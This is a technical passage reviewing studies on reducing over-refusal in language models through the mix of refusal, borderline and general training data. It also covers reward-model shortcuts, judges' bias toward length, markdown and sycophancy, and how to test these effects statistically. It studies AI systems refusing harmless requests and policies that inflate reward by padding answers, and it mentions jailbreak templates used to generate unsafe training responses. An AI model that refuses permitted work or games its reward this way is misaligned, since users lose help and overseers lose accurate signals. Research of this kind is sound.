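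The reduction in over-refusal stayed within the topic. In another comparison, verified counterparts cut over-refusal on the political test from 53% to 5% for Qwen3-8B and from 82% to 29% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. On XSTest, Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate stayed at 13.2% and the DeepSeek model's rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Refusal spread much further, and training Qwen3-8B on political refusals alone raised its XSTest rate from 2% to 74%. A team that adds refusals for one topic may therefore need harmless prompts from many others.

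### Rejected refusals and a new shortcut

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how to build preference pairs for both harmful and safe prompts. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. NVIDIA gets the unsafe responses by adding jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to get around safety training, or by asking models directly and keeping the responses that a safety classifier flags. For safe prompts, the preferred response is a model's answer to the unchanged prompt, and the rejected one is a refusal produced by adding a template that makes the model refuse.

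Five open models write responses to every prompt. After filtering, NVIDIA picks one chosen and one rejected response at random. The variety makes it harder to win by recognizing which model wrote a response. NVIDIA trains its reward model on these pairs together with human preference data on general requests, and doesn't report what the safety pairs contribute by themselves.

The templates could create a new shortcut. Suppose a template produces blunt refusals, while the chosen refusals for harmful prompts are polite and give a reason. A reward model can then rank every pair correctly by learning that blunt refusals are bad and polite ones are good. No pair compares a polite refusal with a helpful answer to a harmless prompt, so the data don't determine which should score higher. A policy could refuse everything politely and keep a high score. Using five models won't prevent this if the template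 makes all of them blunt.

The team can test for this by training a classifier to predict from style alone which refusals were chosen. If it does much better than chance, the chosen and rejected refusals differ too much in style. The simplest remedy is to draw both from one pool, as in the filing cabinet example, where the same refusal is chosen in one pair and rejected in the other.

OpenAI had the more basic problem of too few losing refusals. Mu and colleagues report that after their first training run on human safety comparisons, the model refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. They had asked annotators for varied responses but hadn't specified how often a harmless prompt should come with a bad refusal, and only a third of harmless prompts had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many winning refusals as losing ones. The reward model scored refusals of harmless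 prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data.

To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The new model no longer refused everything, but it refused 15% of harmless prompts in a human evaluation. The short list may be part of the reason, because a model could learn that those 50 refusals are bad without learning that it is bad to refuse harmless prompts in general, though Mu and colleagues did not test this.

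### Rewarding the behavior directly with rules

Mu and colleagues' main proposal avoids relying on the wording of refusals in the data. A language model reads each response during reinforcement learning and estimates whether simple statements about it are true, such as "contains an apology", "is judgmental" or "refuses". The rules specify which of these are desirable for each type of prompt. The total reward is

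R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where R_rm is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is one of the language model's estimates or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generate four responses to every prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these are an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with forbidden content. The loss for a better response a and a worse response b is max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)), which reaches zero once the better one leads by a point.

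Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 2 points to a refusal of a harmless prompt and 1 point to a helpful answer. If the rules subtract w points for refusing, the loss is max(0, 1 + (2 − w) − 1), or max(0, 2 − w). It reaches zero at w = 2, where the refusal's total is 0 and the answer's is 1. The deduction applies however the refusal is worded, as long as the language model classifies it as a refusal.

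The human evaluation mixed harmful and harmless prompts. The model trained with rules produced forbidden content in 2.7% of all its responses and refused 3.0% of the harmless prompts. The model trained on the repaired human data produced no forbidden content but refused 15.3% of the harmless prompts. A model trained only for helpfulness produced forbidden content in 6.4% of all its responses and refused 1.9% of the harmless prompts. The evaluators were members of the research team, but they did not know which model had written each response.

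Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model trained on the repaired human data, which favored refusal. With a smaller policy, over-refusal fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, while unsafe responses rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. For a second reward model, trained on outdated safety data, the rules probably improved safety by ten points and reduced over-refusal only from 3.2% to 2.1%. Mu and colleagues report the ten points as a reduction in over-refusal, but two column headings in their table of raw results seem to be swapped, since otherwise their most cautious model would be among the least safe.

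The method needs a capable language model to judge the responses. On harmless prompts, the combined reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons when the smallest model judged the statements, and in 1.5% when the largest did. Rules also work better for refusals than for qualities such as good essay writing, which are hard to break down into simple statements.

### Choosing prompts near the model's own boundary

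A model learns little from harmless prompts that it already answers, so a team can save effort by finding those it tends to refuse. RASS, the selection method of *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, finds the direction in the model's internal representations that leads from harmful prompts to harmless ones that several models refuse. Each candidate is a harmless rewrite of a harmful prompt. RASS scores it by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the change in representation from the original prompt to the rewrite, then adds the highest-scoring candidates to the dataset. However, the cosine doesn't measure the size of that change, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a prompt is close to the boundary between what the model answers and what it refuses.

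Training with DPO on these prompts brought small gains. On the method's own benchmark, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 32.6% to 31.8%, compared with 32.3% after training on randomly selected prompts, and Qwen2.5's fell from 25.4% to 23.9%, compared with 24.7%. Selection roughly doubled the benefit, but the benefit was at most about three points on either of the two benchmarks. The comparison also left out harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the models got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just refused a little less. RASS needs access to the model's internals and assumes that a linear direction can describe the difference between the groups.

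Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024), in *POROver*, find the boundary by running the model on harmless prompts from OR-Bench. They keep the prompts it refuses and use its refusals as the rejected answers. These refusals are in the model's own words, which makes them better targets than a list of templates. To produce the chosen answers, GPT-4o writes eight candidates for each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo removes any refusals, and a reward model picks the most helpful of the rest.

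For harmful prompts, GPT-4o also writes eight responses, and a safety classifier scores each from 0 to 1. Karaman and colleagues keep a prompt only if one response scores below a threshold τ and another above 1 − τ. They label the safest response as preferred and the least safe as rejected. DPO on both kinds of pair raised the share of harmless OR-Bench test prompts that a Llama 3.1 model answered from 57.6% to 82.1%. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only slightly, from 98.6% to 97.9%. On XSTest, which was not used in training, the share of harmless prompts answered rose only from 89.2% to 90.8%, although there was less room for improvement.

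Another possible shortcut in these pairs is to imitate GPT-4o's style. On harmless prompts, GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, so a policy that prefers text that sounds like GPT-4o wins all of them. This doesn't help on the harmful prompts, where GPT-4o wrote both responses. Resampling the model being trained until it answers some of the harmless prompts itself would weaken the shortcut.

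The harmful half is essential because if a dataset contains only harmless prompts with rejected refusals, a policy that complies with everything wins every pair. Adding a few harmful prompts may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose refusal wins only 50 of 1,000 pairs, and the reward depends only on whether a response refuses. Its weight for refusing is ln(50/950), or about −2.9. With β = 0.5, a model that initially refused 98% of harmful prompts would end up refusing 12%.

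Karaman and colleagues set τ to 0, which removes every harmful prompt. Safety fell significantly, and they suspect that the model learned to comply unconditionally. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a model would have answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and they report only minimal gains on those. At τ = 0.5, which lets in harmful prompts whose best and worst responses differ much less, the model stayed safe but kept refusing many harmless requests. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all gave a similar balance between safety and answering harmless requests.

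## Choosing the proportions of refusal, borderline and general data

A model trained on well-matched pairs can still refuse too much if the dataset contains them in the wrong proportions. Published advice on proportions is hard to apply because "the ratio of safety data" can mean three things.

### Three ratios

The refusal-to-borderline ratio compares the number of harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, with the number of harmless lookalikes, which it should answer. The safety-to-general ratio compares those two groups combined with general data on topics such as cooking and code. The refusal win rate, which applies only to preference data, is the share of pairs containing one refusal and one answer in which the refusal is preferred.

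Suppose a team has 9,000 general pairs, 500 harmful ones and 500 borderline ones. The refusal-to-borderline ratio is 1:1 and the safety-to-general ratio is 1:9. In every harmful pair, a refusal beats a harmful answer. If a helpful answer beats a refusal in every borderline pair, the refusal win rate is 50%, because refusals win 500 of the 1,000 pairs they appear in. But if every borderline pair instead contains two helpful answers, one better than the other, refusals appear only in the harmful pairs and win all of them. Nothing in the data then counts against always refusing, even though the refusal-to-borderline and safety-to-general ratios are unchanged.

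General pairs usually contain two answers and no refusal, so they don't affect the refusal win rate. In supervised fine-tuning, general examples do have an effect, because they lower the share of refusals in the training data. A model that could only raise or lower its refusal rate on all prompts equally would learn to match that share, refusing 5% of the time if 5% of the examples were refusals. A proportion of general data that works well in supervised fine-tuning may therefore do much less in preference training.

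### The Manacá mixtures

After three failed attempts with DPO, Menezes and colleagues switched to supervised fine-tuning for their Portuguese model, using a mix of refusals of harmful prompts, helpful answers to harmless ones, and general data. They later expanded the harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusals, but kept the general data at 200 examples. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and the new model refused half of the harmless test prompts. Two further versions corrected most of this over-refusal.

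| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 (23.5%) |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

v4 added helpful answers and repeated some good examples about people in crisis, because v3 still refused questions such as how to help a friend. It is unclear how much helpful data v4 added, because the counts for v3 imply a general share of 50.2%, not the stated 48.7%. If 48.7% is right, v3 already had about 250 helpful answers.

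These versions changed several things at once, so Menezes and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They held the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The table shows five of the six mixtures, with a 95% confidence interval for each over-refusal rate.

| General share | Refusals as a share of all examples | Harmless prompts refused | 95% interval | Harmful prompts refused |
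|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 19% to 49% | 16 of 16 |
| 30% | 59% | 5 of 34 (14.7%) | 6% to 30% | 16 of 16 |
| 40% | 51% | 3 of 34 (8.8%) | 3% to 23% | 15 of 16 |
| 50% | 42% | 2 of 34 (5.9%) | 2% to 19% | 14 of 16 |
| 60% | 34% | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 5% to 27% | 15 of 16 |

They recommend 40%, which has the best combined score for safety and helpfulness (92.5 out of 100). They suggest that over-refusal starts to rise again above 50%. However, the same formula gives 90.7 at 50% and 90.9 at 60%, so the combined score doesn't support stopping at 50%.

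The scan changed the size of the dataset as well as the general share. Because it kept the refusals fixed, the dataset grew from about 2,000 examples at 10% general data to about 4,500 at 60%. Each model trained for three passes over its data, so the 60% model received more than twice as many updates as the 10% model.

### How little 34 prompts can settle

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. If a model refuses a share p of n test prompts, the limits are

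(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when counts are small. For 3 refusals in 34 it gives a lower limit of −0.7%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 23%. So the recommended mixture might produce a model that hardly ever refuses harmless prompts, or one that refuses nearly a quarter of them. The safety figures are no firmer, because a model that refuses 16 harmful prompts out of 16 could have a true rate as low as 81%.

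The difference between two models can be significant even when their intervals overlap, especially if both answered the same prompts. McNemar's test is better suited to this comparison because it ignores the prompts on which the models agree and checks whether the rest split evenly between them. The fall from 11 refusals to 2 is significant regardless of how many prompts both models refused, with a p-value between 0.004 and 0.02. The rise from 2 to 4 has a p-value of at least 0.5. So the scan gives good evidence that 10% was too little general data for this model, but almost none that 60% was too much.

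Menezes and colleagues call the result exploratory, but they are reluctant to dismiss the rise as noise because it appeared in both groups of harmless prompts. The total rose by two, so each group had one extra refusal. The improvement from v3 to v4 is also unproven on these prompts, with a p-value of at least 0.125.

In the larger and much more informative test, v4 refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts (9.2%, with an interval of 5.8% to 14.3%). Even this test couldn't reliably distinguish v4 from models that refused 5.4% and 14.1%. Only the difference from Tucano-2b4, which refused 21.2%, was statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons.

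For future scans, Menezes and colleagues suggest 150 to 300 prompts per category. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5.9% and 11.8% needs about 360, or somewhat fewer if the two models tend to refuse the same prompts.

### A scan with thousands of test prompts

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested five models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. They fine-tuned the models on mixtures of general examples and refusals, with no borderline examples. Each cell in the table gives the shares of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order.

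| Model | Before training | 70% general | 95% general |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 28.1% / 94.7% | 17.7% / 92.4% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.9% / 88.2% (at 75%) | 8.6% / 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 35.9% / 95.5% | 26.1% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 35.3% / 96.3% | 22.6% / 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 30.6% / 96.0% | 18.8% / 92.0% |

Each of the five models refused the fewest harmless prompts when general data made up 95% of its training data, the highest share tested. Llama trained only on refusals refused every harmless prompt after ten updates, or 320 examples.

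This scan starts roughly where the Manacá scan stopped. Its most refusal-heavy mixture contained 30% refusals, compared with 34% in the last Manacá mixture. Over-refusal kept falling from there, so the rise at 60% in the Manacá scan looks even more like noise, although the languages, models and data all differ. Zbib and colleagues don't claim that the proportions caused the differences, because they didn't equalize the amount of training either.

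With so many prompts, the sampling error on the over-refusal rates is less than one percentage point either way, but the judge's errors are much larger, and adding prompts can't correct them. In a balanced part of a human audit, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 16.7% according to the automatic judge and 23.3% according to the human labels.

### Equal parts refusal and borderline data

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the ratio of refusal to borderline data without adding general data. However, they had already fine-tuned one of their two models, Llama 3.1, on general instructions. Their dataset, Less is Safer, pairs 1,200 harmful prompts with safe responses and 1,200 borderline prompts with helpful ones.

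To choose varied prompts, they used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find preferences in feedback data. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety prompts than on general ones, measured by the difference in log-odds:

score = ln(p_safe/(1 − p_safe)) − ln(p_general/(1 − p_general))

A feature active on 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores about 3, although the two frequencies differ by less than two percentage points, so rare risks still count. An algorithm then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. Without dividing by length, long jailbreak prompts would crowd out short, plain requests because they activate many features. In a separate comparison of 1,200-prompt selections, the average unsafe response rate over six tests was 13.1% with random selection,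 10.9% when picking by features alone, and 8.9% when picking by features per word.

The harmful prompts came from the TRIDENT-Edge dataset, and the borderline ones started as OR-Bench prompts. A Gemini model rewrote each OR-Bench prompt to sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged it, while a second Gemini instance checked that it was still harmless. Gemini also wrote the answers. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of 200 sampled prompts, so perhaps a hundred of the 1,200 are either actually harmful or too innocent to be useful.

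Li and colleagues chose the 1:1 ratio from a grid of 15 mixtures. The table shows the share of 500 harmless validation prompts that each model refused.

| Harmful examples | 600 borderline | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

With 1,200 harmful examples and no borderline ones, the refusal rate was 12.0%. Borderline data clearly helped, and 1,200 examples did better than 600 in every row. Unsafe responses stayed between 1.05% and 1.95% across the grid. But these results don't establish that 1:1 is the best ratio. The chosen mixture's 1.4% is 7 refusals in 500, and its interval of 0.7% to 2.9% includes most of the neighboring results.

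The validation prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts. On five public benchmarks, a Llama 3.1 model trained on the chosen mixture refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts, about twenty times the validation rate. Part of the gap may come from the final training recipe, which used ten times the grid's learning rate.

An ablation by Li and colleagues confirms that both the harmful and the borderline examples matter. When they trained the same model on 2,400 harmful examples alone, it gave unsafe responses to 2% of harmful prompts but refused 56% of harmless ones. With 2,400 borderline examples alone, it gave unsafe responses to 27% of harmful prompts and refused 18% of harmless ones. With the even mixture, these rates were 4% and 28%.

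They then compared Less is Safer with much larger datasets, using the same training recipe for all. The table shows the unsafe response rate averaged over six tests, the over-refusal rate averaged over five, and XSTest separately. Lower is better throughout.

| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: XSTest | Qwen3.5: unsafe | Qwen3.5: over-refusal | Qwen3.5: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
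| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 34.8% | 9.7% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 6.4% | 10.1% | 28.5% | 6.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 59.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% | 41.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 3.9% | 37.4% | 43.2% |

Less is Safer had the best overall balance on both models, but the TRIDENT sets were safer, especially on Qwen3.5. The TRIDENT sets contain no borderline examples, so their high over-refusal rates mostly confirm that such examples are necessary. WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because it includes them, and it did far better on XSTest with both models.

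Less is Safer's lead over WildJailbreak on Llama depends on one benchmark, FalseReject, where the Less is Safer model refused 10.5% of prompts and the WildJailbreak model refused 48.7%. FalseReject's method of writing prompts inspired the one used for Less is Safer. Without FalseReject, the average over-refusal rate is 32.0% for Less is Safer and 23.5% for WildJailbreak, and WildJailbreak would also have the higher overall score under Li and colleagues' measure, 82.4 to 79.5. On Qwen3.5, Less is Safer still leads without FalseReject. WildJailbreak might also have done better with general data mixed in, as its creators intended.

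### The same ratio with different data

The effect of a given ratio depends on what the examples contain. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on tasks such as school math and translation. Without safety data, the tuned Llama 3 model gave unsafe responses to 20.2% of harmful prompts on average. Adding one safety example for every hundred task examples reduced this to 7.5% when the safety examples were drawn at random from the Aegis dataset, but raised it to 59.2% when they were drawn at random from BeaverTails.

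Some responses in BeaverTails are not refusals. In one example, the prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the response complies. The DataRx method uses the model's internal representations to compare each response with the one the model already gives, then picks the examples that would add the strongest refusal signal. DataRx lowered the unsafe rate with BeaverTails to 13.7%. Much of the gain may come from discarding bad responses, since a simpler method that kept only refusals and balanced the types of harm reached 27.9%. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the ratio, safer models generally refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts, and adding more random BeaverTails data made safety worse.

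The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim found with Llama that adding safety data raises over-refusal sharply when the refusals are stock phrases, but hardly at all when they contain only reasons.

For the FalseReject experiments, Zhang and colleagues took a 90:10 ratio from earlier work and tested no other. They mixed 12,000 general examples with 1,300 borderline ones. One of their general datasets contained reasoning problems and apparently little about safety. Trained on it alone, Llama 3 8B handled only 17% of the harmful prompts in one test safely. Adding the borderline examples raised this to 100%, although none of them was a plain refusal. The answers in these examples explain which readings of a request would be unsafe, so they can teach caution as well as helpfulness. The model also scored 100% on harmless prompts, but both scores are useful safety rates, and a model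 that answered every prompt with a cautious overview would score just as well.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) uses an older recipe, which adds a small number of refusals to general data and includes no borderline examples. The table includes a later rerun of this recipe and shows results for a Llama model where possible.

| Source | Model | Method | Mixture | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
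| Lu and colleagues, rerunning *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* | Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 20,000 general, 1,000 refusals | XSTest: 21% of harmless prompts refused |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 100 task examples for each selected safety example | Three harmful sets: 4% unsafe with Aegis, 14% with BeaverTails |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 12,000 general, 1,300 borderline | Hard OR-Bench prompts: 35% refused |
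| Menezes and colleagues | Manacá-1B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,700 general, 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful | 184 harmless prompts: 9% refused |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,200 harmful, 1,200 borderline | XSTest: 35% of harmless prompts refused |
| Zbib and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 95% general, 5% refusals | 10,823 harmless prompts: 26% refused |
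| Zbib and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO after fine-tuning | 10,000 harmful pairs, 10,000 harmless pairs | The same prompts: 31% refused |

These results come from different tests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the mixtures. There is also no agreed ratio of refusal to borderline data. Contrastive refinement used two harmful prompts for each borderline one, while Less is Safer used equal numbers. Xue and colleagues got large improvements with only 248 matched examples.

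### What remains untested for preference pairs

Only the last row of the table involves preference pairs, and it comes from the most direct test so far of the refusal win rate. After supervised fine-tuning, Zbib and colleagues trained each model by DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. In every harmful pair, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer. In one version of the dataset, the harmless pairs contained two helpful answers, so refusal won every pair it appeared in. In the other, a refusal replaced the worse helpful answer, so refusal appeared in every pair and won half of them. The cells again give refusals of harmless prompts, then of harmful ones.

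| Model | Before DPO | Refusal wins 100% | Refusal wins 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% / 92.3% | 17.3% / 88.0% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 28.3% / 94.5% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.8% / 85.7% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 14.7% / 90.3% | 13.8% / 89.4% |

Halving the refusal win rate made little difference, and Llama's over-refusal rose by three points. This may be because the harmless pairs used ordinary prompts, which the fine-tuned models mostly answered already. Making refusals less likely on those prompts may do little for prompts that look dangerous. Training was also light, with one pass at a low learning rate. The experiment didn't include borderline prompts with a refusal as the rejected response, so it is weak evidence against using them.

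Rejected refusals may make training more stable. Without them, one Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, while another that differed only in the order of the data file refused 29.5%. With them, all three Llama runs refused about 31%. But this evidence rests on a single bad run, and the file order may not have been the cause, because the software reshuffled the data anyway.

DPO can sharply reduce over-refusal in some settings. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 11.0% after DPO, while still refusing every harmful one. The paper attributes the drop to DPO's comparison of refusals with compliant answers. However, if the refusal were preferred in every pair, training would reward refusing everything, so such pairs alone can't explain the drop.

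As with supervised data, careful selection can matter more than quantity. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO worked better on 5,406 filtered pairs than on the larger set they came from. With a small Qwen model, an attack that suppresses refusals succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25.0% after training on 5,000 unfiltered ones.

None of these studies varied the refusal win rate in small steps or measured how the best rate depends on β. In theory, β should matter even when the imbalance is small. For example, if a model initially refuses 10% of prompts, can't tell the prompts apart, and is trained on data where refusal wins 60% of its pairs, the best policy would refuse 20% of prompts at β = 0.5 but 87% at β = 0.1. A slight imbalance that does no harm in one training run could therefore cause serious over-refusal in another with a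 lower β.

### Running a small scan

No published ratio transfers reliably, so a team needs to test a range of ratios with its own model and data. Eight to ten short training runs are enough to find a large imbalance.

1. Set a target before training, such as refusing at least 90% of harmful prompts. The choice is expensive. For the four models where Zbib and colleagues found a mixture that met a 95% target, moving up from 90% raised the lowest over-refusal rate by 8 to 23 points.
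2. Collect about 360 borderline and 360 harmful test prompts from sources that contributed nothing to the training data. Add some ordinary requests to catch a model that refuses everything.
3. Start with equal numbers of harmful and borderline pairs, with a rejected refusal in every borderline pair, so that refusal wins half. Then try refusal win rates of 35% and 65%. Keep β and the share of general pairs fixed.
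4. Take the best of those and vary the general share, for example 80%, 90% and 95%. Keep the total number of pairs and updates the same. This unavoidably changes the number of safety pairs, so train one more model on twice as many pairs in the same proportions to see what quantity does by itself.
5. Repeat the most promising mixtures with other random seeds. Zbib and colleagues found that over-refusal varied little between seeds, with standard deviations below 0.6 points, but López-Ávila and colleagues saw differences of up to 6.5 points.
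6. Check a sample of the judge's labels by hand, and compare models on the same prompts with McNemar's test, corrected for the number of comparisons. Among the mixtures that meet the target, choose the one with the lowest over-refusal rate. If the test can't separate the leaders, prefer the one that refuses more harmful prompts.
7. Test the winner again on new prompts, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too good. If six equally good models each had a true over-refusal rate of 9% and made independent errors on 34 prompts, the best of them would refuse only about one prompt on average, or 3%.

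## Removing the advantage of long and heavily formatted answers

After balancing refusals, a team still has to deal with pairs in which both answers try to help. These pairs make up most preference data, and the chosen answer is often longer or has more headings and bullet points. A policy can then score higher by padding its answers, whatever the user asks.

### How padding wins

Raters often struggle to judge complex answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness, according to Wang and colleagues. Even a mild preference for length can have a large effect. Suppose labelers pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens (roughly 75 words), and a reward model fits this with a fixed bonus per token. Each 100 extra tokens then adds about 0.4 points of reward. A policy can keep adding tokens to an answer, whereas it can collect a bonus for refusing only once. With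 500 extra tokens, the padded answer leads by 2 points, and the reward model predicts that labelers would pick it 88% of the time, even if they never saw such a pair.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's benefit came from length. They trained Llama 7B models on WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (machine-made conversations). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and checked how much the reward rose within each band. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals a target L. The last three columns show how often a panel of simulated judges preferred each result to the starting model's answers.

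| Dataset | Mean tokens, before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Wins: ordinary RLHF | Wins: length-only reward | Wins: longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. But the judges' preferences did not depend on length alone. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and no improvement, while the policy trained on the length formula won 56% of the time with only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is because the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, leaving more descriptive writing as the easiest way to lengthen an answer. Without the penalty, the same policy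 wrote 167 tokens and won 53% of the time. Removing the advantage of length is therefore difficult, because some of what comes with it is useful.

Changes to the reinforcement learning stage helped only partly. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers lost to those from ordinary RLHF slightly more often than they won. No change brought answers back to their original length, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward often made training fail. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models, and so to the preference data.

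### Five surface traits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five traits that language models overuse: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A vague answer mentions many aspects of a question without saying anything specific about them. For example, it might say that exercise "supports health" without explaining how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes.

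To isolate a trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting would appear in both. Each trait had 100 pairs, with three human judgments per pair. They then tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

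The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. The models chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to chance, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Across all five traits, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

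By contrast, the reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, while the general-purpose judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The vagueness result is less certain than it looks. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves, because the questions were about language research and needed expertise. The vague answer they print as an example is also a list of labeled categories, so the reward models may have responded partly to its format. The longer answers also added information. In the printed example, the long version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise reduces cortisol, a stress hormone.

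Some of these preferences are visible in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had the feature in question, labelers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Machine labels can be more lopsided. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted in markdown. With ties counted as half a win, a rule of always choosing markdown would have matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's 84%, and GPT-4o's 55%. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time. A team that uses a model to label its data should run this test on the model first.

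### Adding pairs in which the trait loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired the reward models with more data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the trait and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, plus 250 ordinary pairs when the trait was structure or jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

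| Trait | Change in how often the models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

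After the repair, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models preferred the longer answer about 45% of the time, which is closer to the human rate of 34%, but they disagreed with people about as often as before. A model's overall rate can be close to the human rate even if it prefers the longer answer in different cases than people do.

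For structure and sycophancy, the repair pushed the models away from a preference that people shared or held more strongly than the models did, and disagreement may have risen slightly. A team should find out what people prefer before treating a trait as a fault.

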